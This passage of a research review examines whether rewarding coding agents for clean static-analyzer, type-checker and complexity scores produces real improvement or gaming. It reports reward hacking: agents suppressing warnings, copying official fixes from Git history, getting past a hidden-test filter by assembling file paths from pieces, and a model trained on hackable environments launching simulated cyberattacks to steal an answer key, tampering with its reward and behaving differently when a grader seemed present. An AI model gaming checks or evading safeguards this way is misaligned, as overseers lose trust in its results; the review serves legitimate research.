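| Yao and colleagues, security | no directive described | empty programs, programs with only comments |
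| Yao and colleagues, types | yes, with `# type: ignore` | none |
| Ouyang and colleagues | yes, with `# pylint: disable` | none |

The researchers noticed shortcuts that left the program useless, which are easy to spot because the code fails its tests or is visibly empty. In the experiments where models could clearly suppress warnings, a model that did so would have produced working programs with excellent scores, which is the result the researchers hoped for. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that suppression was rare.

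Yao and colleagues' ablation provides most of what is needed to test whether rewarding models for passing mypy leads them to suppress errors or use `Any` more often. They trained the same models on the same puzzles with and without mypy in the reward. They have released their code and datasets, so others could repeat the training. Researchers could count the suppressions and uses of `Any` in both sets of answers, then rerun mypy with the suppression comments removed. If the models trained with mypy used these shortcuts more often, the reward would be the likely cause.

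A negative result with the Qwen models that Yao and colleagues used might not apply to other models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable graders. One of the simplest accepts any solution with a particular string in a comment, which is very close to how a suppression directive works. Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became better at exploiting graders they hadn't seen, whether or not the prompt asked for it, while Qwen models improved only when asked.

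### What experiments with other graders add

Researchers know much more about cheating on tests and other automatic graders than about cheating on analyzers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, considers it almost true by definition that training strengthens cheating that scores well. The same argument applies to analyzers.

Agents working in whole repositories have found shortcuts that single-function tasks don't offer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that retrieved the official fix from a project's Git history or copied a finished implementation from a build folder, during both training and evaluation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports agents passing tests with a published fix instead of writing their own. The lack of reported suppression in short puzzles is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do with a shell, a settings file and many warnings.

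Cheating can also persist outside the tasks where a model learned it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that they could cheat, then tested them on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. A model can pass such tests only by cheating or by writing special cases for them. Some versions had first been given character training, which is meant to give a model good values, but this did not prevent the reward hacking.

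In a much larger experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). The model learned to cheat, then engaged in seriously harmful behavior in simulated evaluations, including unauthorized cyberattacks to obtain an answer key and tampering with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out such attacks. When an evaluation had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehavior, the trained model appeared well behaved.

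Its behavior therefore depended on whether it seemed to be facing a grader. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as this kind of behavior, in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its actions to what it believes the grader rewards.

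A coding model that learned reward-seeking from tests might also hide lint warnings when it believed a linter was grading it, even if it was never trained with one. To show that a lint reward caused a model's `noqa` comments, researchers would therefore have to compare that model with one trained on the same tests without the lint reward.

### How far a suppression habit might spread

The Anthropic result suggests that a model trained on lint scores might suppress warnings mainly when a linter is visible. But adding a suppression comment is a much smaller act than a cyberattack, so the behavior could spread more widely. Astral Codex Ten describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes, which a model produces without planning, from goal-seeking behavior, which develops over many steps. He suspects that only reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary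 use.

Adding `# type: ignore` to a difficult line could easily become a reflex. If nostalgebraist's theory is right, a model trained to do this would keep doing it when nobody was grading its types. But he bases the theory on his everyday use of two models and hasn't tested it in a controlled experiment. In Transluce's logs, an agent weighed fixing type errors against adding `@ts-nocheck`, so suppression can also be a deliberate choice.

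Suppressing warnings seems less likely to make a model generally harmful. Astral Codex Ten contrasts the Anthropic result with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. That effect disappeared when the user had asked for the insecure code for a class, so the apparent reason for an action may affect what a model learns from it. Programmers suppress warnings for many legitimate reasons, so a model could learn to do the same without associating it with cheating.

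Researchers could test both possibilities by giving a lint-trained model the same repositories with and without a visible linter. If it adds suppressions only when the linter is visible, it is probably responding to a grader. If it adds them at the same rate in both conditions, and more often than a model trained on tests alone, the reward has changed how it writes code in general.

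## Experiments that show agents analyzer reports while they work

The experiments below give models analyzer feedback during a run, with their weights fixed. Because the weights don't change, the experiments can't show what a model would learn from an analyzer reward, but they do show what current models do when given a number and asked to lower it. A training algorithm would have to select from those behaviors.

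### The five arms of Metrics-in-the-Loop

Chapados and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. After each turn in which an agent changes code, their software measures the changed functions and adds a short message to the agent's context. They compared five versions, or arms.

| Arm | Message after a turn that changes code |
|---|---|
| No feedback | none |
| Reminder | general advice on maintainable code, without measurements |
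| Complexity | the same advice and a list of changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 |
| Coverage | the same advice and a list of changed functions containing new or edited lines that the agent's own tests don't run |
| Combined | the same advice and both lists |

The reminder arm is a placebo control, because any message sent after every turn might make an agent write tidier code. The effect of the complexity list is therefore the difference in results between the complexity arm and the reminder arm.

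The advice tells the agent to reread each function it changed, simplify nested branches, move distinct responsibilities into clearly named helper functions, and replace repeated branches with shared logic or lookup tables. It also says not to "create arbitrary one-line wrappers", scatter related logic across meaningless helpers, delete required behavior or weaken tests. So every agent that received messages had been told to extract functions and warned against the crudest ways of doing it.

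Four models worked in every arm. Two were proprietary (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) and two had openly available weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They worked on three Python benchmarks:

- **Commit0:** The agent rebuilds a library from its specification. Chapados and colleagues used 25 libraries.
- **SlopCodeBench:** The agent extends its own program through three to eight successive specifications. Its context starts afresh each time, but the code remains. The experiment used 35 problems.
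- **SWE-EVO:** The agent updates an existing project to its next release. The experiment used 35 updates from six projects.

The main measure of structure was the erosion index, the share of size-weighted complexity in functions with a complexity above 10. The complexity list used a stricter limit of 6, so an agent that brought every function within it would reduce the index to zero. Hidden tests checked whether the finished code worked.

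### How far the erosion index fell

The table separates the effect of the reminder from the further effect of the complexity list.

| Benchmark and model | Change from the reminder alone | Index with the reminder | Further change from the complexity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
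| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.002 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| Commit0, GLM | −0.021 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.078 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.036 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, the complexity list removed nearly all the erosion that remained with the reminder. On both benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the list's effect excluded zero for every model.

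Haiku's index on SlopCodeBench fell by about 0.43, and the reminder accounted for 0.383 of that, or roughly nine-tenths. Without the reminder arm as a placebo, the researchers would have credited the complexity measurements with the whole improvement. For Luna, the reminder accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement.

Coverage reports didn't have the same effect as complexity reports. In the coverage arm, the index on SlopCodeBench was 0.056 to 0.108 higher than in the reminder arm for three of the models, so the fall in the complexity arm depended on what the report was about. But the complexity report contained both a target and a measurement of the agent's own functions. Chapados and colleagues suggest adding an arm that states the limit of 6 without measuring anything, which would show how much of the effect comes from the target alone.

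On SWE-EVO, the complexity list lowered the index by only 0.003 to 0.011, from an average of 0.330 in the starting code. The interval excluded zero for two of the four models. Most of the code existed before the agent started, and the messages covered only functions the agent had just changed.

The agents responded to the list. On SlopCodeBench, they edited 87–94% of the listed functions again, and 94–97% of the listed functions ended within the limit. On Commit0, 46–94% ended within the limit. In the reminder arm, 1–18% of the functions that had exceeded the limit ended within it across the two benchmarks. Agents that also received the coverage list acted on the complexity list less often.

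### Putting the extracted functions back

An agent can lower the erosion index by removing branches or by moving them into new functions, which leaves the total number of branches unchanged. Chapados and colleagues checked which of these had happened, in four steps:

1. They paired final programs for the same task, one from an arm with complexity reports and one from the reminder arm, and calculated the difference in the index.
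2. In both programs, they treated every function called from only one place as if its code stood inside its caller. This is called inlining.
3. They calculated the difference in the index again.
4. They counted the branches in each whole program.

In the order-import example, the program calls each of the three new helpers from only one place, so inlining them restores the original function and its complexity of 18. If another import function also called `_check_fields`, that helper would stay separate, and inlining the other two would bring the original function's complexity to only 13. The procedure therefore still rewards moving code into a helper when the program reuses it.

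The next table shows how much of the difference in the index remained after inlining and how the total number of branches changed. Each cell gives the complexity arm first and the combined arm second. The percentages remaining are calculated from the published differences.

| Model | Commit0: difference remaining | Commit0: branches | SlopCodeBench: difference remaining | SlopCodeBench: branches |
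|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17% / 24% | +1% / +1% | 10% / 15% | −16% / −21% |
| GLM | 23% / 3% | 0% / −4% | 14% / 18% | −16% / −21% |
| Haiku | 17% / 46% | +4% / −6% | 67% / 115% | −4% / −18% |
| Luna | 28% / 33% | −16% / −16% | 9% / 8% | −14% / −17% |

On Commit0, 3–46% of the difference remained. On SlopCodeBench, 8–18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Haiku's percentages on SlopCodeBench mean little because the reminder had left almost no erosion to remove, so small changes produce large ratios.

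On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM wrote programs with about as many branches as before, so their lower scores came almost entirely from where they put the branches. On SlopCodeBench, the total number of branches fell by 14–21% for the three models with large improvements. Missing features, which would also reduce the number of branches, probably don't explain much of this fall, because the share of hidden tests passed hardly changed in the complexity arm.

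Inlining can also hide real simplification. If an agent removes eight of a function's 40 decisions and divides the rest among helpers, inlining those helpers produces a function with a complexity of 33 instead of 41. Both are above 10, so all of the function's weight still counts as eroded. The 8–18% of the improvement that remained on SlopCodeBench therefore doesn't measure how much of it was real. The procedure also merged helpers that the agents hadn't written for the complexity report, including some by the libraries' original developers. Chapados and colleagues present it as a sensitivity check and don't claim that it isolates the effect of extraction.

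### Gaming or useful decomposition?

The evidence for gaming is strongest for GLM on Commit0. With both lists, its index fell by 0.096, but after inlining the difference was only 0.003, and the program had 4% fewer branches. The lower index is therefore poor evidence that the logic became simpler.

Still, the splits usually made sense. The researchers read the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts. These are the two models whose branch counts stayed nearly flat on Commit0, so even agents that mostly moved branches around seem to have chosen reasonable boundaries.

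The review was small, and Chapados and colleagues call it illustrative. It left out Luna, whose index fell the most. The advice against arbitrary wrappers may also have prevented worse splits, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that sees only a complexity score.

Some measures that the agents didn't see also improved on SlopCodeBench. DeepSeek, GLM and Luna wrote less verbose programs, and the hidden tests ran a larger share of their code (for Luna, only in the complexity arm). On Commit0, the complexity list had no detectable effect on that share.

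Both readings are partly right. Most models reorganized their code on Commit0 without simplifying it much, but did some of both on SlopCodeBench. The agents weren't deceiving anyone, because the messages asked them to lower complexity and recommended extraction as a way to do it. But if the index were used as a training reward, it wouldn't favor a thoughtful division of the code over an arbitrary one.

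The practical question is whether the reorganized code is easier to change later. Chapados and colleagues propose a benchmark with long sequences of change requests to compare the cost and correctness of changes to code written with and without feedback. SlopCodeBench is already a short version of this test, since its agents keep extending their own programs. Programs with lower erosion did not pass more hidden tests at the end.

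### Possible losses in correctness

Chapados and colleagues report no detectable effect on hidden-test results for any individual model, but the intervals are wide. On each benchmark, at least one interval includes a loss of six percentage points or more.

On SlopCodeBench, with the four models pooled, the combined arm's test pass rate was 1.7 points lower than the reminder arm's (interval −3.6 to +0.1). Two other analyses suggest that this loss is real.

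One is a mixed model, a regression on the pooled test results of all four models that allows for differences between tasks and runs. It gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (interval 0.70 to 0.96), so the odds of passing a test were about 18% lower in the combined arm. If 75% of tests pass with the reminder, this odds ratio implies a pass rate of about 71% in the combined arm.

The other analysis accounts for the 82 of 1,400 SlopCodeBench runs, across all arms, whose results are missing from the main analysis. When the researchers counted the missing results as zero, the estimated loss grew from 1.7 to 4.0 points. With a less extreme unfavorable value, it was 2.3 points. The intervals for both new estimates excluded zero. Counting every missing run as a complete failure is pessimistic, but leaving them out means assuming that the feedback had nothing to do with their failure.

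There was no sign of this loss with the complexity list alone, where the pooled difference on SlopCodeBench was +0.3 points (−1.2 to +1.8). That list lowered erosion about as much as the combined report did, so a team that only wants less erosion has little reason to add coverage. Measuring coverage was also slow, since rerunning the agents' tests on SlopCodeBench typically took 33–44% as long as the model's own work for DeepSeek and GLM.

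On Commit0, the combined arm's gain was 0.1 points after the researchers added two more runs per library in the combined and reminder arms and excluded programs on which the hidden test suite couldn't run. Before those changes, the gain was 3.1 points (−0.1 to +6.3).

Those tests were hard to keep hidden. On Commit0, a filter initially blocked file paths containing suspicious words, but agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. The researchers excluded 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden material or the finished library code. On the other two benchmarks, stricter isolation by the operating system blocked every attempt.

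Two of the three researchers, Chapados and Gagné, work for Nera Software, which describes its product in a job advertisement as an AI engine that turns business requirements into production-grade software. Nera would benefit if cheap feedback made agents' code better, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the researchers did publish the inlining results that weaken their main finding.

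### CodeScene reports and riskier edits

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) saw a similar shift towards extraction with a different metric. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, they had an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B refactor 24,620 competition programs in C++, Java and Python. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

The agent worked on each program twice. In one run, it looked for maintainability problems itself. In the other, it could call a tool from the company CodeScene that lists structural problems and scores the file from 1 to 10, and it was told to continue until the tool reported no more problems. It had no access to the tests in either run.

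| Language | Runs that raised the score, without tool / with tool | Programs that passed the tests, without tool / with tool |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 30.6% / 69.6% | 62.1% / 59.8% |
| Java | 46.9% / 81.8% | 77.2% / 68.6% |
| Python | 43.0% / 77.2% | 82.4% / 78.7% |

Server failures could account for the entire 2.3-point drop in C++, so the figures don't show that the feedback led to worse edits. The tool's server failed in 575 of the 9,825 C++ runs, almost 6%, before the agent had finished any refactoring, and the researchers counted these as failed runs. Excluding them would favor the tool, because the failures were more common on long, badly structured files. In Java, server failures affected under 1% of runs, so most of the 8.6-point drop must have another cause. Hagatulah and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater risk of structural edits.

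When the agent had the tool, function extraction in Java rose from 6% to 45% of all refactoring operations. The number of extractions roughly tripled, from about 11,100 to 34,900, but part of the increase in share came from the agent renaming far fewer variables.

The new functions often needed many inputs from the code around them. In Java, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 in the original programs to about 2,800 after refactoring without the tool and 4,825 with it, so the feedback strengthened an existing tendency. An erosion index would reflect the benefit of these splits but not the longer argument lists.

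The tool's effect also depended on the code's initial quality. Hagatulah and colleagues counted a refactoring as effective if the program passed its tests and its score rose. The tool made effective refactorings more likely for files that started above an estimated score of 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, and less likely for files that started below those scores.

The agent sometimes stopped trying to improve the score. In one of seven session logs that the researchers read, it tried three times to remove a warning about a search function, then decided that the structure was natural for the algorithm and left it alone. It faced no penalty for stopping, but a model trained on the score might have had a reason to split the function anyway.

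This experiment had no equivalent of the reminder arm. The two versions differed in their instructions as well as tool access, so the measurements may not account for the whole effect. One of the researchers, Borg, works for CodeScene.

### Sending Pylint and Bandit warnings back for repair

*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on lint and security warnings. GPT-4o first wrote programs for 470 Python tasks. The researchers ran Pylint and Bandit, a security analyzer, on the programs, inserted the warnings into the code at the relevant lines, and asked GPT-4o for a corrected version. They repeated this up to ten times, showing one, two, three, five or all of the warnings each time.

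The table gives the percentage of programs with each kind of issue before and after the process, for two of the five settings.

| Measure | One warning per round | All warnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Security issues (Bandit) | 43.8% → 15.3% | 44.7% → 14.3% |
| Convention messages (Pylint) | 85.6% → 32.6% | 84.2% → 12.3% |
| Warnings (Pylint) | 59.1% → 21.7% | 54.6% → 10.8% |
| Refactor messages (Pylint) | 15.5% → 3.5% | 15.4% → 2.9% |
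| Errors (Pylint) | 20.8% → 15.5% | 20.4% → 14.5% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 36.8% → 47.5% | 38.2% → 47.8% |

Errors were the hardest to remove. Many of those that remained were import errors, which Pylint reports when it can't find a package. If the package was missing from the researchers' machine, no sensible change to the program would have fixed the error.

Repairs also introduced a security issue in about 5% of the rounds, and Pylint's message about too many branches became more common overall. Removing other lint warnings can therefore make a program more complex.

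The higher test pass rate isn't independent evidence of quality, because GPT-4o saw the errors from failed tests in later rounds and the researchers used the same tests to choose between versions. They also didn't include a comparison in which GPT-4o was asked for ten revisions without analyzer reports. They cite an earlier experiment on the same tasks by Alrashedy and Aljasser, in which directly asking GPT-4 to improve its code reduced the share of insecure programs from 40.2% to 25.1%. With Bandit's reports, the share fell to 7.4%. Asking for improvements without reports therefore achieved a substantial part of the reduction there too.

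### Were the warnings fixed or silenced?

Blyth and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o added suppression comments, but their method would have accepted them. It kept a new version of a program if that version passed the tests and its weighted warning total was no higher than before. Each security issue added 10 to 30 points to the total, and each Pylint message added 3. Adding `# nosec`, Bandit's suppression comment, would remove the points for a security issue without affecting the tests.

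The warnings that disappeared suggest that many repairs were genuine. GPT-4o removed all the warnings about unused imports and missing timeouts, and 83–89% of those about missing docstrings. Fixing these faults takes about as little effort as suppressing the warnings, and the prompt asked for fixes. But the published rates would be the same if GPT-4o had suppressed some of the harder warnings with comments.

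One of the paper's examples shows another way to lose a warning. The program was meant to count the rows in a database table:

```python
# Original query
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"

# GPT-4o's replacement
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Bandit flagged a possible SQL injection through `table_name`, and GPT-4o responded with a parameterized query. But SQLite, the database in this program, allows the `?` placeholder only for values, not for table names. The new query always fails, so the function prints an error instead of returning a count. Blyth and colleagues describe the issue as resolved. The code contains no suppression comment, so a search for `# nosec` would not reveal the problem.

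Tests could catch this mistake, but the method protected only programs that already worked. If the old and new versions both failed their tests, it kept the one with fewer warnings. Between 62% and 64% of the programs failed at the start, and more than half still failed at the end. For those programs, the method would treat deleting the code that caused a warning as an improvement. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which studies external feedback on rule violations, argues that the constraints on an agent's repair must include keeping the feature.

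The process also gave GPT-4o no way to reject a warning. In the same example, Pylint flagged an exception variable called `e`, and the model renamed it `db_error`. Blyth and colleagues call that naming warning debatable. Joos and colleagues criticize earlier repair systems for likewise assuming that every warning needs a fix.

### Comparison with simply trying again

A feedback loop gives a model several chances to improve its answer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared methods that made the same number of model calls. One method fed analyzer warnings back to the model for repair. Another, best-of-n, generated several answers and picked one using a ranking that included analyzer results.

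With equal numbers of calls, the feedback loop clearly beat best-of-n only on the analyzer's own issue counts. A language model judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-n's for all four models compared. Such judges have their own biases, but this one didn't supply the feedback used in the loop.

Kadam also found that the loop reduced correctness on the HumanEval+ benchmark by up to 9.94 points compared with a single answer, even though it checked each revision against public tests. The losses occurred in the two models that had done best with a single answer. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither the loop nor any other method changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam therefore attributes much of the HumanEval+ loss to the benchmark itself, which the models had probably seen during training and on which the best ones had little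 room to improve.

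## Whether lint and complexity scores predict anything worth optimizing

An agent that honestly fixes every warning achieves little unless code with fewer warnings is better. It could be better because it contains fewer bugs, because later changes to it succeed more often, or because agents need less compute to work on it.

### A comparison of clean and messy repositories

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave the same, but one has far fewer SonarQube warnings. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

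AI agents made one version of every pair. For three pairs, they started with clean private code from SonarSource and made it messier by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, they started with public projects and fixed SonarQube's warnings module by module. The agents ran the tests throughout to check that behavior hadn't changed.

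In the pairs that agents made by cleaning code, the clean version has 73–88% fewer warnings per 1,000 lines but only 5–9% less cognitive complexity (a measure that penalizes nesting and breaks in control flow). In the pairs they made by degrading code, the clean version has 87–98% fewer warnings and 18–84% less cognitive complexity.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. The instructions described the desired behavior without naming any files, and hidden tests checked the result. The table shows how results differed between the clean and messy code.

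| Tasks | Hidden tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in one very complex function or class | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20% |
| 14 across several modules | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −51% |
| 6 controls, where both versions are alike | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75% |
| All 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −34% |

Clean code didn't help the agent pass more tests, though it passed over 90% of them on both versions, which left little room for improvement. Clean code did make the work somewhat cheaper. The evidence for this is noisy, because the most expensive of ten identical runs typically used 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. Leaving out the controls, the clean version was cheaper for 16 tasks and more expensive for 11, a split that could easily arise by chance. The drop in returns to edited files is more consistent, since it occurred in all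 six pairs. (The 75% drop in the control tasks comes from just three re-reads.)

The tasks in very complex code showed no token savings. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute this to function extraction, which spreads the same logic over more places that the agent has to find and read. The effect depended on how the cleaning agent had split the code. In the project commons-bcel, it had replaced two very large functions with short ones that call named helpers. One task took 35% fewer input tokens because the agent doing it could search for the right helper by name. In genie, the cleaning agent had added helpers around the main logic but left that logic intact, and one task took 8% more input tokens.

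Good names may matter more than the absence of warnings. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an experiment in which uninformative names cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing classes from 87.3% to 58.7%. In another experiment, on twelve Java classes, fixing SonarQube's warnings barely changed language models' judgments of the code's readability, while renaming had the largest effect. An analyzer can check whether a name follows a convention but not whether it describes the function.

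### The objection to AI-cleaned code

An AI produced three of the "clean" versions by clearing warnings, so they may not resemble code that a good programmer would call clean. Sonar's *Your AI bill is a code quality problem* responds that building pairs in both directions, from messy to clean and from clean to messy, rules out an effect of the construction process. This reasoning is sound in principle, because if agents found AI-edited code easier to work with, that would favor the clean version in three pairs and the messy version in the other three.

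However, the results are inconclusive because there were so few pairs. Output tokens fell by 9–17% in the three pairs that agents had cleaned. In the three that agents had degraded, they fell by 13.5% in one and rose by 1–2% in the others. We would expect this pattern if AI-edited code took fewer tokens to work with, whatever its quality.

Comments are another possible explanation. In one of the degraded pairs, the clean version had about 8,200 more comment lines, which took tokens to read. After Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in that pair, the agent went from using 1.2% more input tokens on the clean version than on the degraded one to 18% fewer. They also removed suppression comments from both versions of four pairs, and found no sign that these had caused the differences in token use.

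AI-cleaned code is a poor stand-in for good human code, but it is the right thing to study for predicting what an analyzer reward would produce, because a model trained to lower SonarQube's warning count would also edit code until the warnings disappeared. In this study, the cleaned code may take less effort to work on, but it didn't lead to more passing tests.

### How code changes over repeated extensions

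The minimal pairs test one change at a time, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 models as they repeatedly extended their own programs. The benchmark's current version has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, each of which adds a new specification. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code and must build on that code at later checkpoints. The agent never sees the tests.

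Besides the erosion index, Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity:

```
            lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code
verbosity = -----------------------------------------------------------
                                  all lines
```

They wrote 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as variables used only once, and counted each line once even if it matched several.

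Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92. The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which grew by 96%. The density of wasteful patterns, the part that most resembles a linter's output, grew by 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories and up to 30 commits from each one's history.

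| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code scores much worse, but the comparison is uneven. The agents wrote new programs from scratch, and each checkpoint added substantial features, while many commits in an established project are small. The researchers also drew some of their patterns from code that agents had written, so agents' code is more likely to match them. A fairer comparison would have people solve the same problems.

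### Erosion and later failures

An early post about the benchmark, *slop code bench*, reported that agents' progress was constrained when erosion accumulated. The current paper gives little support for this. It correlates several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the test pass rate and cost at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
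|---|---|---|
| Erosion index | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity | −0.046 | 0.218 |
| Maximum cyclomatic complexity | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted failures. The table doesn't include verbosity as a whole, but neither of its two components did much better. Line count was the best predictor of both outcomes, but it accounted for only about 4.5% of the variation in pass rates (0.212²). These are simple correlations, so differences between models and problems could be hiding a real effect.

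A prompt experiment gives stronger evidence of causation. Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid, among other things, overlong functions, heavy nesting and "casts to get around type checking". Erosion fell by 34–58%, but the share of checkpoints at which every test passed stayed at 11.2% for one model and fell from 10.7% to 9.2% and from 14.8% to 9.2% for the other two. Chapados and colleagues showed agents complexity lists, which also lowered erosion without a detectable gain in correctness.

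### What makes inherited code harder to extend

Two other experiments compared agents' work on code written by agents and by people. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python repositories. The agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own.

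Agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on the developers' code. But about two-thirds of the agent-written starting versions already failed tests for earlier tasks. When the agents' code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, they did about as well as on the developers' code (+2.7 points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

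In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. In most combinations of model and benchmark, agents then solved fewer follow-up tasks on the rewritten code than on the original, by up to 13.1 points. Many traditional metrics, including measures of structural complexity, didn't explain the difference. Changes to input validation and error handling predicted it better.

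Task size may explain part of the disagreement. The developers' changes in Pan and colleagues' benchmark typically affected 17 lines in one file, while Patel and colleagues saw their largest gap on a benchmark with longer changes across several files. Differences in validation and error handling are differences in program behavior that the existing tests had missed. The main problem in both experiments therefore seems to be faulty or altered behavior, which an erosion index doesn't measure.

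### Older evidence on size, complexity and bugs

Long before coding agents existed, researchers were studying whether these metrics predict bugs. The main difficulty is that long functions have both more branches and more places for bugs, so complexity can predict bugs without causing them. Controlling for size means comparing pieces of code of the same length to see whether the more complex ones have more bugs.

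*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) suggests that complexity adds little information beyond line count. The library it examines has about one decision for every four executable lines, and the number of lines predicts the number of decisions almost perfectly (adjusted R² = 0.925). That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the analysis forces the fitted line through zero. The paper also finds no support for a link between conventional metrics and defects in this library.

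*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) cites earlier work in which lines of code and cyclomatic complexity were among the best complexity measures for predicting security vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that complexity helps once size is known, because complexity would also predict vulnerabilities if it mostly reflected size. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of software metrics, notes that the predictive power of structural metrics varies substantially between languages, contexts and study designs.

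The evidence for linter warnings is mixed but somewhat better. *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (2021) examines PMD's warnings in every file and commit of 23 open-source projects. Changes that introduced bugs had a higher density of warnings on two measures with a popular default set of rules, but on only one with all of PMD's rules, so the extra rules may have weakened the signal. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) cites a study in which warnings from PMD and FindBugs ranked files by their risk of defects about as well as models built to do so. Developers can use such a ranking to decide where to look for bugs, but it doesn't show that clearing the warnings would remove them.

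The size of a change also distorts agents' warning counts. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran SonarQube on agents' merged bug fixes and found that the differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the number of changed lines. A reward based on the raw number of new warnings could therefore mostly favor shorter changes.

### Four kinds of warning

The case for rewarding a clean report depends on the kind of rule:

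- **Likely bugs:** These warnings have the most direct link to failures. If a rule correctly reports that a program uses an undefined name, correcting the name removes that fault. But such warnings are a small part of the total. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, maintainability problems dominated, while bugs were less frequent but often severe.
- **Type errors:** PMD and FindBugs aren't type checkers, so the older studies of their warnings don't settle how well type errors predict bugs. A type error shows that the code and its declared types disagree. Either could be wrong, and a wrong declaration may never cause a failure in Python, which normally ignores type annotations when it runs.
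- **Style:** The density of wasteful patterns barely predicted failures in SlopCodeBench. Trivedi and Schmitt's results suggest that clearing a mixture of mostly maintainability warnings may save tokens. A team may also want a consistent style for its own sake.
- **Complexity:** This has the weakest case as a predictor of failures, since much of what it measures is size. Very long functions can still be expensive for an agent to search, as in commons-bcel.

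### Why optimization can break a correlation

Even a strong correlation between a score and bugs in existing code doesn't show what will happen when an agent tries to improve the score. Suppose a codebase has 40 functions with a complexity above 10, 8 of which contain a bug (20%), and 160 simpler functions, 8 of which contain a bug (5%). These figures don't show that simplifying the 40 complex functions would lower their bug rate to 5% and so prevent about six bugs.

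Now an agent splits each complex function into four simple ones without changing the logic, and each bug ends up in one of the pieces. The 160 new functions contain the same 8 bugs, but the code looks four times as reliable because the bug rate per function has dropped from 20% to 5%, the same rate as for the functions that were simple to begin with.

The correlation between warnings and defects often has a common cause. Careful programmers may both follow naming conventions and write thorough tests, and easy tasks may lead to code that is both tidy and correct. An agent that only tidies its code improves its score without being more careful or having an easier task.

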